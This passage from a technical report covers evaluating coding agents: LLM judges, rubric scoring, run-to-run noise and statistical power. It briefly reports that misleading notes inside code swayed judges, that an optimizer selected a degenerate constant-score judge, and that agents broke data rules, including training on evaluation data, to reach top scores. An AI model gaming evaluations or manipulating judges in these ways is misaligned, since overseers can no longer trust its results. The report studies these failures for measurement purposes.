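A fixed output format reduces the number of replies without a readable verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, often because the model had repeated itself until it reached the length limit. After the software required a separate field for the verdict, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge. In Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard's study, Qwen3-4B produced a usable verdict for only 44% of pairs, so its results leave out more than half of them. But a fixed format doesn't stop a judge from giving different verdicts on the same code, and the flip rates in Ayyagari's table come from runs that already used one.

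If a judge compares two answers, the team can ask it twice with the order swapped and accept a verdict only if it picks the same answer both times. This exposes a judge that favours one position, but it doesn't make an inaccurate judge accurate. Averaged over both orders, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right on only about 53% of the code-generation pairs. Swapping also doesn't help with a misleading comment inside the code, because the comment moves with the answer. In Ayyagari's small test of swapping, the flip rates were about the same in both orders, so run-to-run variation has to be addressed separately.

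Taking a majority vote over several readings is the obvious one. How well it works depends on how evenly the judge is split.

| Chance of the judge's more common verdict | Flip rate with one reading | Flip rate with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking a majority vote over several readings nearly eliminates the judge's occasional slips but does little for patches on which it is evenly divided. Averaging the readings is usually better. If three of five rate a patch highly similar to the reference, the patch counts as 0.6 instead of 1. Averaging five readings would reduce the typical net change on 369 patches from about four to about two.

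Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, and the extra readings need not be expensive. Ayyagari's two pilot studies collected about 3,700 verdicts for roughly $33, less than one cent each. At that price, five readings of 369 patches would cost about $16, although long patches would cost more than chat answers. The team should also check that the provider isn't returning saved replies, which would make the judge look steadier than it is.

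Repeating a judgment doesn't correct a bias that affects every run. With the note about tone, a majority vote by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would have confirmed the wrong answers. A panel of different models may help, because one model's biases can offset another's. Ayyagari recommends reporting results from at least two judges from different model families. The notes about tone, refinement and authority shifted both Qwen models in the same direction, so a panel of those two would have shared the error. Neither study tested whether a panel's combined verdict was steadier than the best single judge's.

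Atlassian's own remedy was to merge its four grades into two. Suppose the judge reads four unchanged patches twice.

| Patch | First reading | Second reading | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | low both times |
| B | 4 | 3 | high both times |
| C | 2 | 3 | changes from low to high |
| D | 3 | 3 | high both times |

Raising patch C's grade by one is enough to increase the share of highly similar patches from 50% to 75%. On the original scale, the same change would raise the average grade by 0.25, which is about 8% of the distance from 1 to 4. Merging the grades therefore triples the effect of a one-grade change that crosses the boundary, while other one-grade changes no longer have any effect.

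Merging grades makes the total steadier if the judge's grades vary mostly between 3 and 4, whose labels barely differed in Atlassian's instructions, but less steady if they vary mostly between 2 and 3. The team could check by having the judge grade a few dozen patches ten times each and counting the changes at each step of the scale. It could then move the boundary between the merged grades or use the average grade.

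Repeated readings can also show which patches need a closer look. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard suggest sending a case to tests or a human reviewer when two readings disagree or when swapping the order changes the verdict. If a judge changed its verdict on 12.5% of 369 patches, the rate for Gemini on Arena-Hard over ten runs, engineers would have about 46 to check. They would also need to check a sample of the others, because a judge can be wrong in the same way every time.

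## How well do LLM judges agree with tests and with people?

A judge can be reliable, giving the same verdict every time, without being valid, which means that its verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an accident that shows the difference. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and selected the version that came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the surrounding software recorded a default of 3 every time.

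This version gave the same score every time, regardless of the code. Even so, the average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because 3 was a safer guess than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The optimizer chose this version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

### Four ways to judge a patch

| Design | Input | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
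| Similarity to a reference | The patch and the human solution | How alike they are | Marks down correct solutions that look different |
| Direct scoring | The task and one patch | A grade | Often gives good and bad patches the same grade |
| Pairwise comparison | The task and two patches | The better patch | Both patches may be wrong |
| Repository checklist | The task, one patch and a list of requirements | The weighted share of requirements met | The list may be wrong or incomplete |

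HULA's judge graded similarity. To see the problem with this, take the earlier task of giving free shipping on orders of $50 or more:

```python
# Reference patch
return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

# Wrong: an order of exactly $50 still costs $5 to ship
return 0 if total > 50 else 5

# Correct
if total < 50:
    return 5
return 0
```

A judge that grades similarity to the reference will tend to prefer the wrong version, because that version differs from the reference by only one character, while the correct one has a different structure.

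Correct patches often look different from the reference. Gerek and colleagues examined patches that had passed their tests on SWE-bench Verified, and 62% contained fewer than half of the lines that the reference patch added. The figure was 38% under a looser measure that ignores variable names. An LLM can recognize similar code even when the wording differs, so HULA's judge probably marked down fewer correct patches for looking different than text-matching software would have. But it was still instructed to assess how similar the code was, and similar code may not work.

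Direct scoring and pairwise comparison don't need a reference. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 judge models on 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard later used the same pairs.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
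| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |

The top three are reasoning models, and they did far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not one. Today's models would presumably do even better. But the tasks come from programming contests, where the problem statement contains everything the judge needs to know, and a patch to a large repository is harder to assess.

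When open models graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B graded the correct answer higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong answer higher in 7%, and it gave equal grades in the rest. If a coin toss settled the ties, QwQ-32B would be right 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both answers together. Judging answers in pairs therefore suits comparing two versions of an agent, but it can't show whether either patch is good enough to merge.

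A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 73% of the pairs it wrote itself. Mistakes may be harder to spot when a stronger coding model makes them.

### Writing a checklist for each task

Gerek and colleagues developed a judge that uses neither tests nor the text of the reference patch. They propose it as a way for companies to compare agents on their own repositories. All five researchers work for Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work. The method, adapted from earlier work on choosing the best of several patches, has four steps.

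1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the task description and the repository as it stood before the change, without its version history. It explores the code to find out what a correct patch would have to do.
2. The agent writes a checklist, called a rubric. Each criterion states one property that a judge can check from the task description and the patch alone, and any correct solution should be able to satisfy it. The criteria cover where the changes are, whether they do what the task asked, whether they damage anything else, and how the program should behave.
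3. The agent gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). Criteria about adding tests or documentation can have a weight of at most 1.
4. A judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task description, the patch and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not. It has no access to the repository and doesn't see the weights.

Score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

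The only information the agent receives about the reference patch is its length. For a patch that changes *L* lines, the agent aims for about 8 + *L*/12 criteria, up to 60. The median rubric had 10 criteria.

In one task, a Django date field crashed when somebody entered an enormous year. Django already caught other invalid dates and returned the typed values as text. One agent handled the new error the same way, but the reference patch returned "0-0-0".

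| Criterion, abridged | Weight | Agent's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the relevant production file | 2 | met | met |
| Catches the overflow error | 3 | met | met |
| Keeps the existing fallback text for both errors | 2 | met | not met |
| Changes the code that builds the date | 3 | met | met |
| An enormous year no longer causes the error | 3 | met | met |
| Other invalid dates still return the fallback text | 3 | met | met |
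| Doesn't weaken existing tests | 1 | met | met |
| Returns the fallback text when the year is too large | 3 | met | not met |
| Valid dates still work | 2 | met | met |

The agent's patch scores 22/22 (1) on the rubric, and the reference scores 17/22 (0.77). The official tests accept only "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions, and all fifteen agents' patches failed them. The rubric gave credit for a reasonable fix that the tests rejected. But the reference lost points for not returning the existing text, and that requirement also looks over-specific.

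A rubric cost a median of $0.25, and judging each patch cost about half a cent. For the earlier example of 369 tasks and 36,900 runs, the rubrics would cost roughly $100 and the judging $190, compared with $73,800 for writing tests. Long company patches would cost more to judge, and the cost of running the agent would stay the same.

### How well the checklists match the tests

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. They measured agreement with the tests by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For one task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one:

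AUROC = (pairs in which the passing patch scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7, and two failing ones score 0.8 and 0.7. Among the four pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the passing patch scores higher in two, lower in one and the same in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. A perfect judge gets 1 and a random one averages 0.5.

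The average was 0.826 across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. It was 0.838 on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to tune the instructions for writing rubrics. On 27% of the 400 tasks, every passing patch outscored every failing one, while on 9% the rubric did no better than chance.

The scores work less well as absolute grades. Reference patches averaged 0.81, and 9% scored below 0.5. Among patches that failed their tests, 18% scored at least as high as the average passing patch. A team therefore can't pick a score such as 0.8 and treat every patch above it as finished.

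The researchers ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches, and this ranking almost matched the one by resolve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Systems that solved more tasks also tended to write failing patches that met more of the criteria. But resolve rates ranged from 25% to 79%, so the correlation is weak evidence that the scores can distinguish versions whose resolve rates are only a point or two apart.

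For the weakest system, passing patches scored 0.48 higher on average than failing ones, but for the strongest the gap was only 0.06. Gerek and colleagues suggest that strong agents' failing patches come closer to a full solution. The test results partly support this, since the share of failing patches that passed at least some of the target tests rose from 4% for the weakest system to 30% for the strongest. Yet the scores followed the same pattern among patches that passed none of those tests, so strong agents may also write more convincing wrong code.

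### Repeatable scores and wrong verdicts

The judge was quite consistent when the rubric stayed the same. Over five readings of 400 patches, the standard deviation of a patch's score averaged 0.02, and 275 patches got the same score every time. When the rubric was rewritten for the same task, scores moved by about 0.11 on average, and the variation was about four times as large as between readings. A team can avoid these shifts by keeping one rubric per task, but any mistake in that rubric then affects every version of the agent in the same way.

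The judge's mistakes can be hard to explain. One Django task required changing one setting, and four systems submitted patches that made only that change. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

In another Django case, a patch passed every official test but broke a kind of database query that the tests didn't cover. The rubric had a criterion for exactly this behaviour, and the patch scored 0.08. The low score was justified, but partly for the wrong reasons. Most of the lost points came from other criteria, some of which required the reference patch's own method or concerned behaviour that the patch had preserved.

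Passing patches that resembled the reference still scored higher, averaging 0.87 compared with 0.78 for those written differently, even though the rubric writer has no access to the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished training after the benchmark's solutions were public, so it may have memorized some of them.

### When the judge favours the new version

The earlier formula for generated tests assumed that both versions' patches were equally easy to judge. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, checked this assumption for LLM judges, using 35 published sets of results from one simple coding agent run with different models and settings. With *a* and *w* now standing for the shares of the old version's correct and wrong patches that the judge accepts, the formula gains a term:

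judged gain = true gain × (*a* − *w*) + δ

where δ is the effect of judging the two versions differently. Suppose *a* − *w* is 0.6 and the true gain is two points. An even-handed judge would report 1.2 points. If it also accepted an extra 5% of the new version's wrong patches, and 40% of that version's patches were wrong, δ would add two points and the judged gain would be 3.2. The judge would report a gain of two points even if the new version were no better.

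Li compared 20 pairs of versions using each of three judges and found a detectable difference of this kind in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't confirm. The judges also accepted more wrong patches from more capable agents, and a follow-up with another agent showed the same pattern. Some of those patches may have been good ones that faulty tests rejected, as in the date-field case. Li notes that an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

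Correcting for a judge's error rates, as measured on the old version, raised the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by *a* − *w*, which also magnifies δ. Li recommends getting trusted labels for both versions' current patches on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%.

### Agreement with people

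Tests can't grade readability or estimate how much work a broken program needs. Wang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 1,962 programs, scored from 0 to 5 by the effort needed to make them ready for use. A program scored 5 needs no work, one scored 3 or 4 runs correctly but needs tidying, one scored 1 or 2 needs repair, and one scored 0 isn't worth repairing. They made most of the flawed programs by damaging good ones in controlled ways, such as removing an input check. They ran tests to check whether each program worked, and a programmer with 14 years' experience set the final score.

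When the hopeless programs were excluded, the judges' rankings correlated with the human-checked scores at 0.33 to 0.49, depending on the method and the judge model (DeepSeek-V3.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). Text-similarity measures correlated at only 0.11 to 0.15. All the judges were too harsh, with average scores of 1.39 to 2.36 compared with the programs' true average of 2.94.

The LLM judges were worse at assessing code quality than at telling whether a program worked. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.05 to 0.15 at distinguishing polished programs from working but untidy ones. Text similarity scored higher, at 0.25 to 0.33, possibly because the untidy programs were damaged copies of polished ones.

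Judging an agent's behaviour means reading a log of everything it did. In *SWE-Misbehavior*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three people label 200 agent runs and compared their majority verdicts with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The table shows the rate of agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Judge | Read the right files | Followed instructions | Left the environment intact | Used reasonable resources |
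|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% (0.85) | 72.0% (0.37) | 92.5% (−0.01) | 93.5% (−0.02) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% (0.08) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% (−0.01) | 70.5% (−0.03) | 74.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

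The correction matters when violations are rare. Suppose the people flag two of the 200 runs and the judge flags two different ones. They agree on 98% of the runs, but the judge has missed every violation, and κ is −0.01. The last two columns show the same agreement and κ for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas mainly to the rarity of violations, and the values are very uncertain with so few cases. But a judge of misbehaviour is only useful if it finds the rare cases, and the 98% figure is not evidence that this one can. Most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. Following instructions was the hardest category, probably because the judge had to track the agent's actions throughout the run.

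People also disagree with one another, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses that disagreement as a baseline for interpreting how well LLM judges agree with people in software engineering. For example, if two engineers agree on only 75% of runs, a judge that agrees with them on 72% does nearly as well as another engineer.

### Cheap filters and fixed checks

There is a good case for using judges as filters, because at half a cent per patch, a team could score everything its agent writes and have engineers look at the lowest scores first. The unmet criteria would also show engineers where to start, which a failed test often doesn't. Judges are especially good at rejecting code that is clearly wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, most judges reliably recognised programs written for an entirely different task.

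LLM judges can still miss errors that a simple program would catch. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy contained a stray line that stopped Python from loading the file, and Gerek and colleagues' judge gave the patch a score of 0.94. A syntax checker would have rejected it immediately, without needing the project's full environment.

Wahi argues that such deterministic checks should override the judge, so that a patch that fails one is rejected even if the judge approves it. For a coding agent, these checks could include compiling the code, running any existing tests and rejecting changes to protected files. HULA already ran compilers and linters before an engineer saw the code.

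Wahi's examples show why a judge's approval isn't enough. In one, a program never released memory and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. In another, the judge praised code as "defensive" for catching every error, but the code silently discarded them. These judges were too generous, while Wang and colleagues' were too harsh, so a team can't assume that judges always err in the same direction.

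There is less evidence that the remedy works. Wahi's fixed checks and rollback rules stopped 13 changes in about 50 rounds of automatic prompt rewriting, but there was no comparison run without them. Most of the work concerned legal documents, in test sets of 9 to 100 cases. People had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories in the code-quality set, and a model adjusted to match those scores had labelled the other 39. Making the judge write its reasons before its score improved it most, raising exact agreement from 23 repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%).

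A team can also show the judge the results of the checks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, five of six LLM reviewers rejected fewer acceptable patches when they received official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. In the other, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference. A rule outside the judge works whether or not the judge uses the results.

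### Judges that decline to answer

Most judges give a verdict even when they have little basis for one. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) studies a system in which one agent forms an opinion of a program, another breaks that opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims. The system picks the program with more confirmed claims. On pairs from CodeJudgeBench, it was right only 20.7% of the time, mostly because it declared ties. It had often asked the same questions about both programs, so the answers gave it no basis for choosing between them.

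The researchers made the system abstain whenever the questions were identical. This improved its judgments, but it answered only about half of the pairs and got 36.9% of those right. The same model answered every pair and was right 73.4% of the time when asked directly which program was correct.

Other methods withhold a verdict when the judge's confidence is below a threshold. A team uses cases with known answers to set the threshold so that, for example, no more than 5% of the verdicts the judge gives are wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this approach to factual questions. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web for evidence, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the case to a person. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge narrow several answers to a shortlist and choose one only if the choice meets a set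 standard of reliability.

For code, the evidence could come from running a test instead of searching the web. But such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Li's results suggest that a new version of an agent can break this assumption, so a team would have to label some of the new version's patches and recheck the threshold before relying on it.

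## How many runs does it take to detect a small improvement?

A coding agent's score can rise by a point or two even when the agent hasn't improved. The score also depends on which tasks the team chose, chance differences between the agent's runs and, if an LLM judge did the scoring, chance differences in its grading. Each of these can change the score by about as much as the 1 to 2% gains that HULA's team wanted to detect.

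### The choice of tasks

HULA resolved 37.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If those tasks were a random sample from a large supply of similar ones, another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the true rate. For a share *p* of *N* tasks,

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*) = √(0.372 × 0.628 / 500) ≈ 0.022

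or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 33% to 41%. On the 369 internal tasks, where the judge rated 38.5% of the patches highly similar, the standard error is 2.5 points.

If HULA attempted each task only once, the 2.2 points also include noise from the agent itself. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

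total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance from the runs

An agent might solve one task every time, another never, and a third half the time. Its benchmark score falls if the sample includes more tasks that it never solves. The score also varies between runs because of the tasks it solves only half the time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of tasks.

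If a team tests two versions on separate samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.2, or 3.1 points, so a gain has to reach about six points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Testing both versions on the same tasks works better, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | New version solves it | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
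| Old version solves it | 131 | 55 |
| Old version fails | 65 | 249 |

The 380 tasks with unchanged results give no evidence about which version is better. On the other 120, the new version wins 65 and loses 55, a net gain of ten tasks, or two percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about √120 / 500, or 2.2 points. These numbers are invented but realistic. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. Pairing therefore lowers the gain needed for significance from about six points to just over four, but that threshold is still too high for HULA's team.

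Pairing helps much more when a team also repeats the runs. Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4. The benefit can be larger for closely related versions. When two models started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training), the choice of tasks on SWE-bench Verified produced only about a sixth as much noise as the runs did, so repeating the runs could remove nearly all the uncertainty.

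### How much an agent's score varies by itself

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation directly. They tested three open models in two harnesses, at temperature zero and at the temperature each model's developers recommend. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, where a run is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

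| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% to 26.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% to 25.2% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% to 65.0% | 1.1 |

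Within each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A team that ran each version of its agent once could easily report a three-point gain even if the two versions were identical.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons and increased it in four. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness, so a team that chose it for repeatability would have been testing a much worse agent.

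The runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first differing token was the fifth at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature zero. In one Django task, two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B agreed for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

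The study's median standard deviation, 1.5 points, implies that two runs of an unchanged agent give different results on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks, nearly as many as the 120 in the earlier table. An engineer who looked through those 120 tasks for the effects of a new prompt would mostly find differences due to chance.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when it repeatedly ran many agent configurations on four tasks. Even among genuine attempts, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, and 46.1% came from differences between configurations.

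The models in Bjarnason and colleagues' study are weaker than the best agents of late 2026. An agent that reliably solves most of a benchmark has fewer tasks that it solves on some runs and fails on others, so its score should vary less. Nobody has published HULA's run-to-run variance, so 1.5 points is a stand-in for it.

### One attempt, the best of several, or all of them

Repeated runs also allow a team to report more than an average. Three measures are common:

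- pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed.

If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *m*. With seven successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 70%. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts. One of them contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

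DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The agent solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five tries, but it solved fewer than one in six in all five tries. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures.

For an engineer who asks for one patch, the relevant measure is pass@1. The higher figure for pass@*k* is useful only if something, such as a good test or a careful reviewer, can pick out the working patch. For an agent that works through a backlog unattended, pass^*k* is more relevant because it measures how reliably the same request succeeds when repeated. A change can raise one measure and lower another, so a team should decide beforehand which one to improve.

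### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose each version is run on the benchmark *n* times and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain δ were exactly that large, the observed gain would fall short half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

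δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a gain of two points takes nine runs of each version (*n* = 8.8), and detecting a gain of one point takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the same figures, and the table also shows figures for the least and most variable configurations they tested.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
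|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, an average of about 426,000 each. Running two versions 36 times each on 500 tasks takes 36,000 attempts, or about 15 billion tokens. At $1.52 per attempt, the price in the earlier cost example, confirming a one-point gain would cost about $55,000. Confirming a two-point gain would cost about $13,700.

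A team that tries many changes needs even more runs. On average, one in 20 changes that have no effect will look like a significant gain or loss at the 5% level. Testing at the 1% level reduces these false alarms but raises the number of runs needed from 36 to 53.

The formula also treats the tasks as fixed, so it covers only whether the new version is better on these 500 tasks, while a company wants to know whether it will be better on next month's. Wang criticises error bars that leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. With 36 runs of each version, the noise from the runs falls to about 0.35 points. If the noise from the choice of tasks is a sixth of the single-run noise, as in Wang's example, it is also about 0.35 points, and more runs won't reduce it. The combined noise is then 0.5 points, which lowers the chance of detecting a true one-point gain from 80% to about 50%. The chance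 would probably be lower still for versions that differ more than Wang's two models did.

If a change is free and easy to undo, a team needs less certainty and can keep whichever version scores higher. With one run of each version and σ at 1.5 points, it would keep the better one 83% of the time if the true gain was two points, and 68% of the time if it was one. Those odds are decent for rewording a prompt, but poor for moving to a more expensive model or announcing an improvement.

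### Repeating one task 52 times

A benchmark of 500 tasks averages out much of the randomness that a user sees on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the same job many times. Each agent edited a working program to improve its predictions of which US flights would leave late. They scored each edited program on a million flights the agent hadn't seen, using the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

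The main study tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing, 0.0107. Comparing two agents on the same model by their average scores over three runs each put the weaker agent ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws of three runs.

They then used nearly the same power formula to estimate how many attempts various comparisons would need.

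| Comparison | Difference | Attempts needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller model | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent, larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst agent, smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

The researchers chose the widest gaps between agents after seeing the results, which makes those gaps look easier to detect than they are. A single prediction task also can't show how much agents vary when they fix bugs.

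Making a few attempts still helped produce a better program. Choosing the best of three attempts on a separate set of flights raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as moving to the larger model did. But ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on the flights meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring attempts. Someone who picked the top score without reading the code would very likely have picked one that broke the rules. The gains also shrank to about a third of their size on flights from the following year.

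### What an imperfect judge does to a real gain

An LLM judge can change its verdict when it rereads the same patches, but this is usually the smaller source of noise. Ayyagari found that on Arena-Hard, a set of chat questions, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate. A perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved, because 500 questions were too few. The judge's changing verdicts alone would have left three unresolved.

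Systematic errors do more damage. As with generated tests, they shrink a real gain by a constant factor if the error rates are the same for the old and new versions. This factor is sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's *J*. Sensitivity is the share of correct patches the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong patches it rejects. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong patches equally often, which cannot detect any gain.

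For HULA's judge, Pasuksmit and colleagues reported only the F1 score, 0.67. If precision and recall were both 0.67, the judge would have accepted about 125 of the 186 patches that passed their tests and about 61 of the 314 that failed. Its specificity would then be about 0.80, and *J* would be 0.67 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.47. A true gain of two points would appear as about one. If the judge was more lenient, as the 2024 figures suggest, *J* would be about 0.54, and the gain would still appear as about one point.

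For the 369 internal tasks, the run-to-run standard deviation would be about 1.7 points instead of 1.5, because there are fewer tasks to average over. The power formula then gives the following:

| Scored by | Runs per version for a 2-point gain | For a 1-point gain | Gain detectable with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 12 | 48 | 3.1 points |
| HULA's judge, with *J* at 0.47 | 54 | 213 | 6.5 points |

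Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With the five runs per version in the earlier cost example, we could detect only fairly large improvements, and only very large ones if we used the LLM judge.

The table assumes that the judge makes the same errors on Jira tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, that judged scores vary as much between runs as test results do, and that the tests are right. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. This is the weakest assumption, because Li found detectable differences in more than half of the comparisons between versions. If the rates differ, the measured improvement will be wrong, and extra runs will make a team more confident in it without correcting it.

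### Correcting the judge with human labels

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can try to reverse their effect. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, does this:

corrected score = (judged score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HULA's judge rated 38.5% of the patches for Atlassian's internal tasks highly similar. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected estimate of the share of tasks HULA solved is about 40%. If it is instead the lenient judge reconstructed from the 2024 figures, which accepts 82% of working patches and 28% of failing ones, the estimate is about 19%. Both judges have an F1 of 0.67, so the published figures are compatible with either estimate.

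People have to label a sample of patches to find the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of that sample. In the paper's example, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten points. The example is favourable, because its corrected score is close to zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

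Prediction-powered inference takes a simpler route. The judge scores every patch, and people label a random sample of them. The team then measures how much the judge overrated or underrated the sample, and subtracts that:

corrected score = judged score on all patches − (judged score − human score) on the sample

If the judge accepts 38.5% of all patches, but accepts 40% of a sample in which engineers accept 34%, subtracting the 6-point difference gives a corrected score of 32.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly, and uses the human labels alone when the judge is useless. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, even the plain version has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen.

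Their formulas show how much HULA's judge would contribute if engineers labeled 200 random patches, the judge scored an unlimited number, and *J* were 0.47.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 points |

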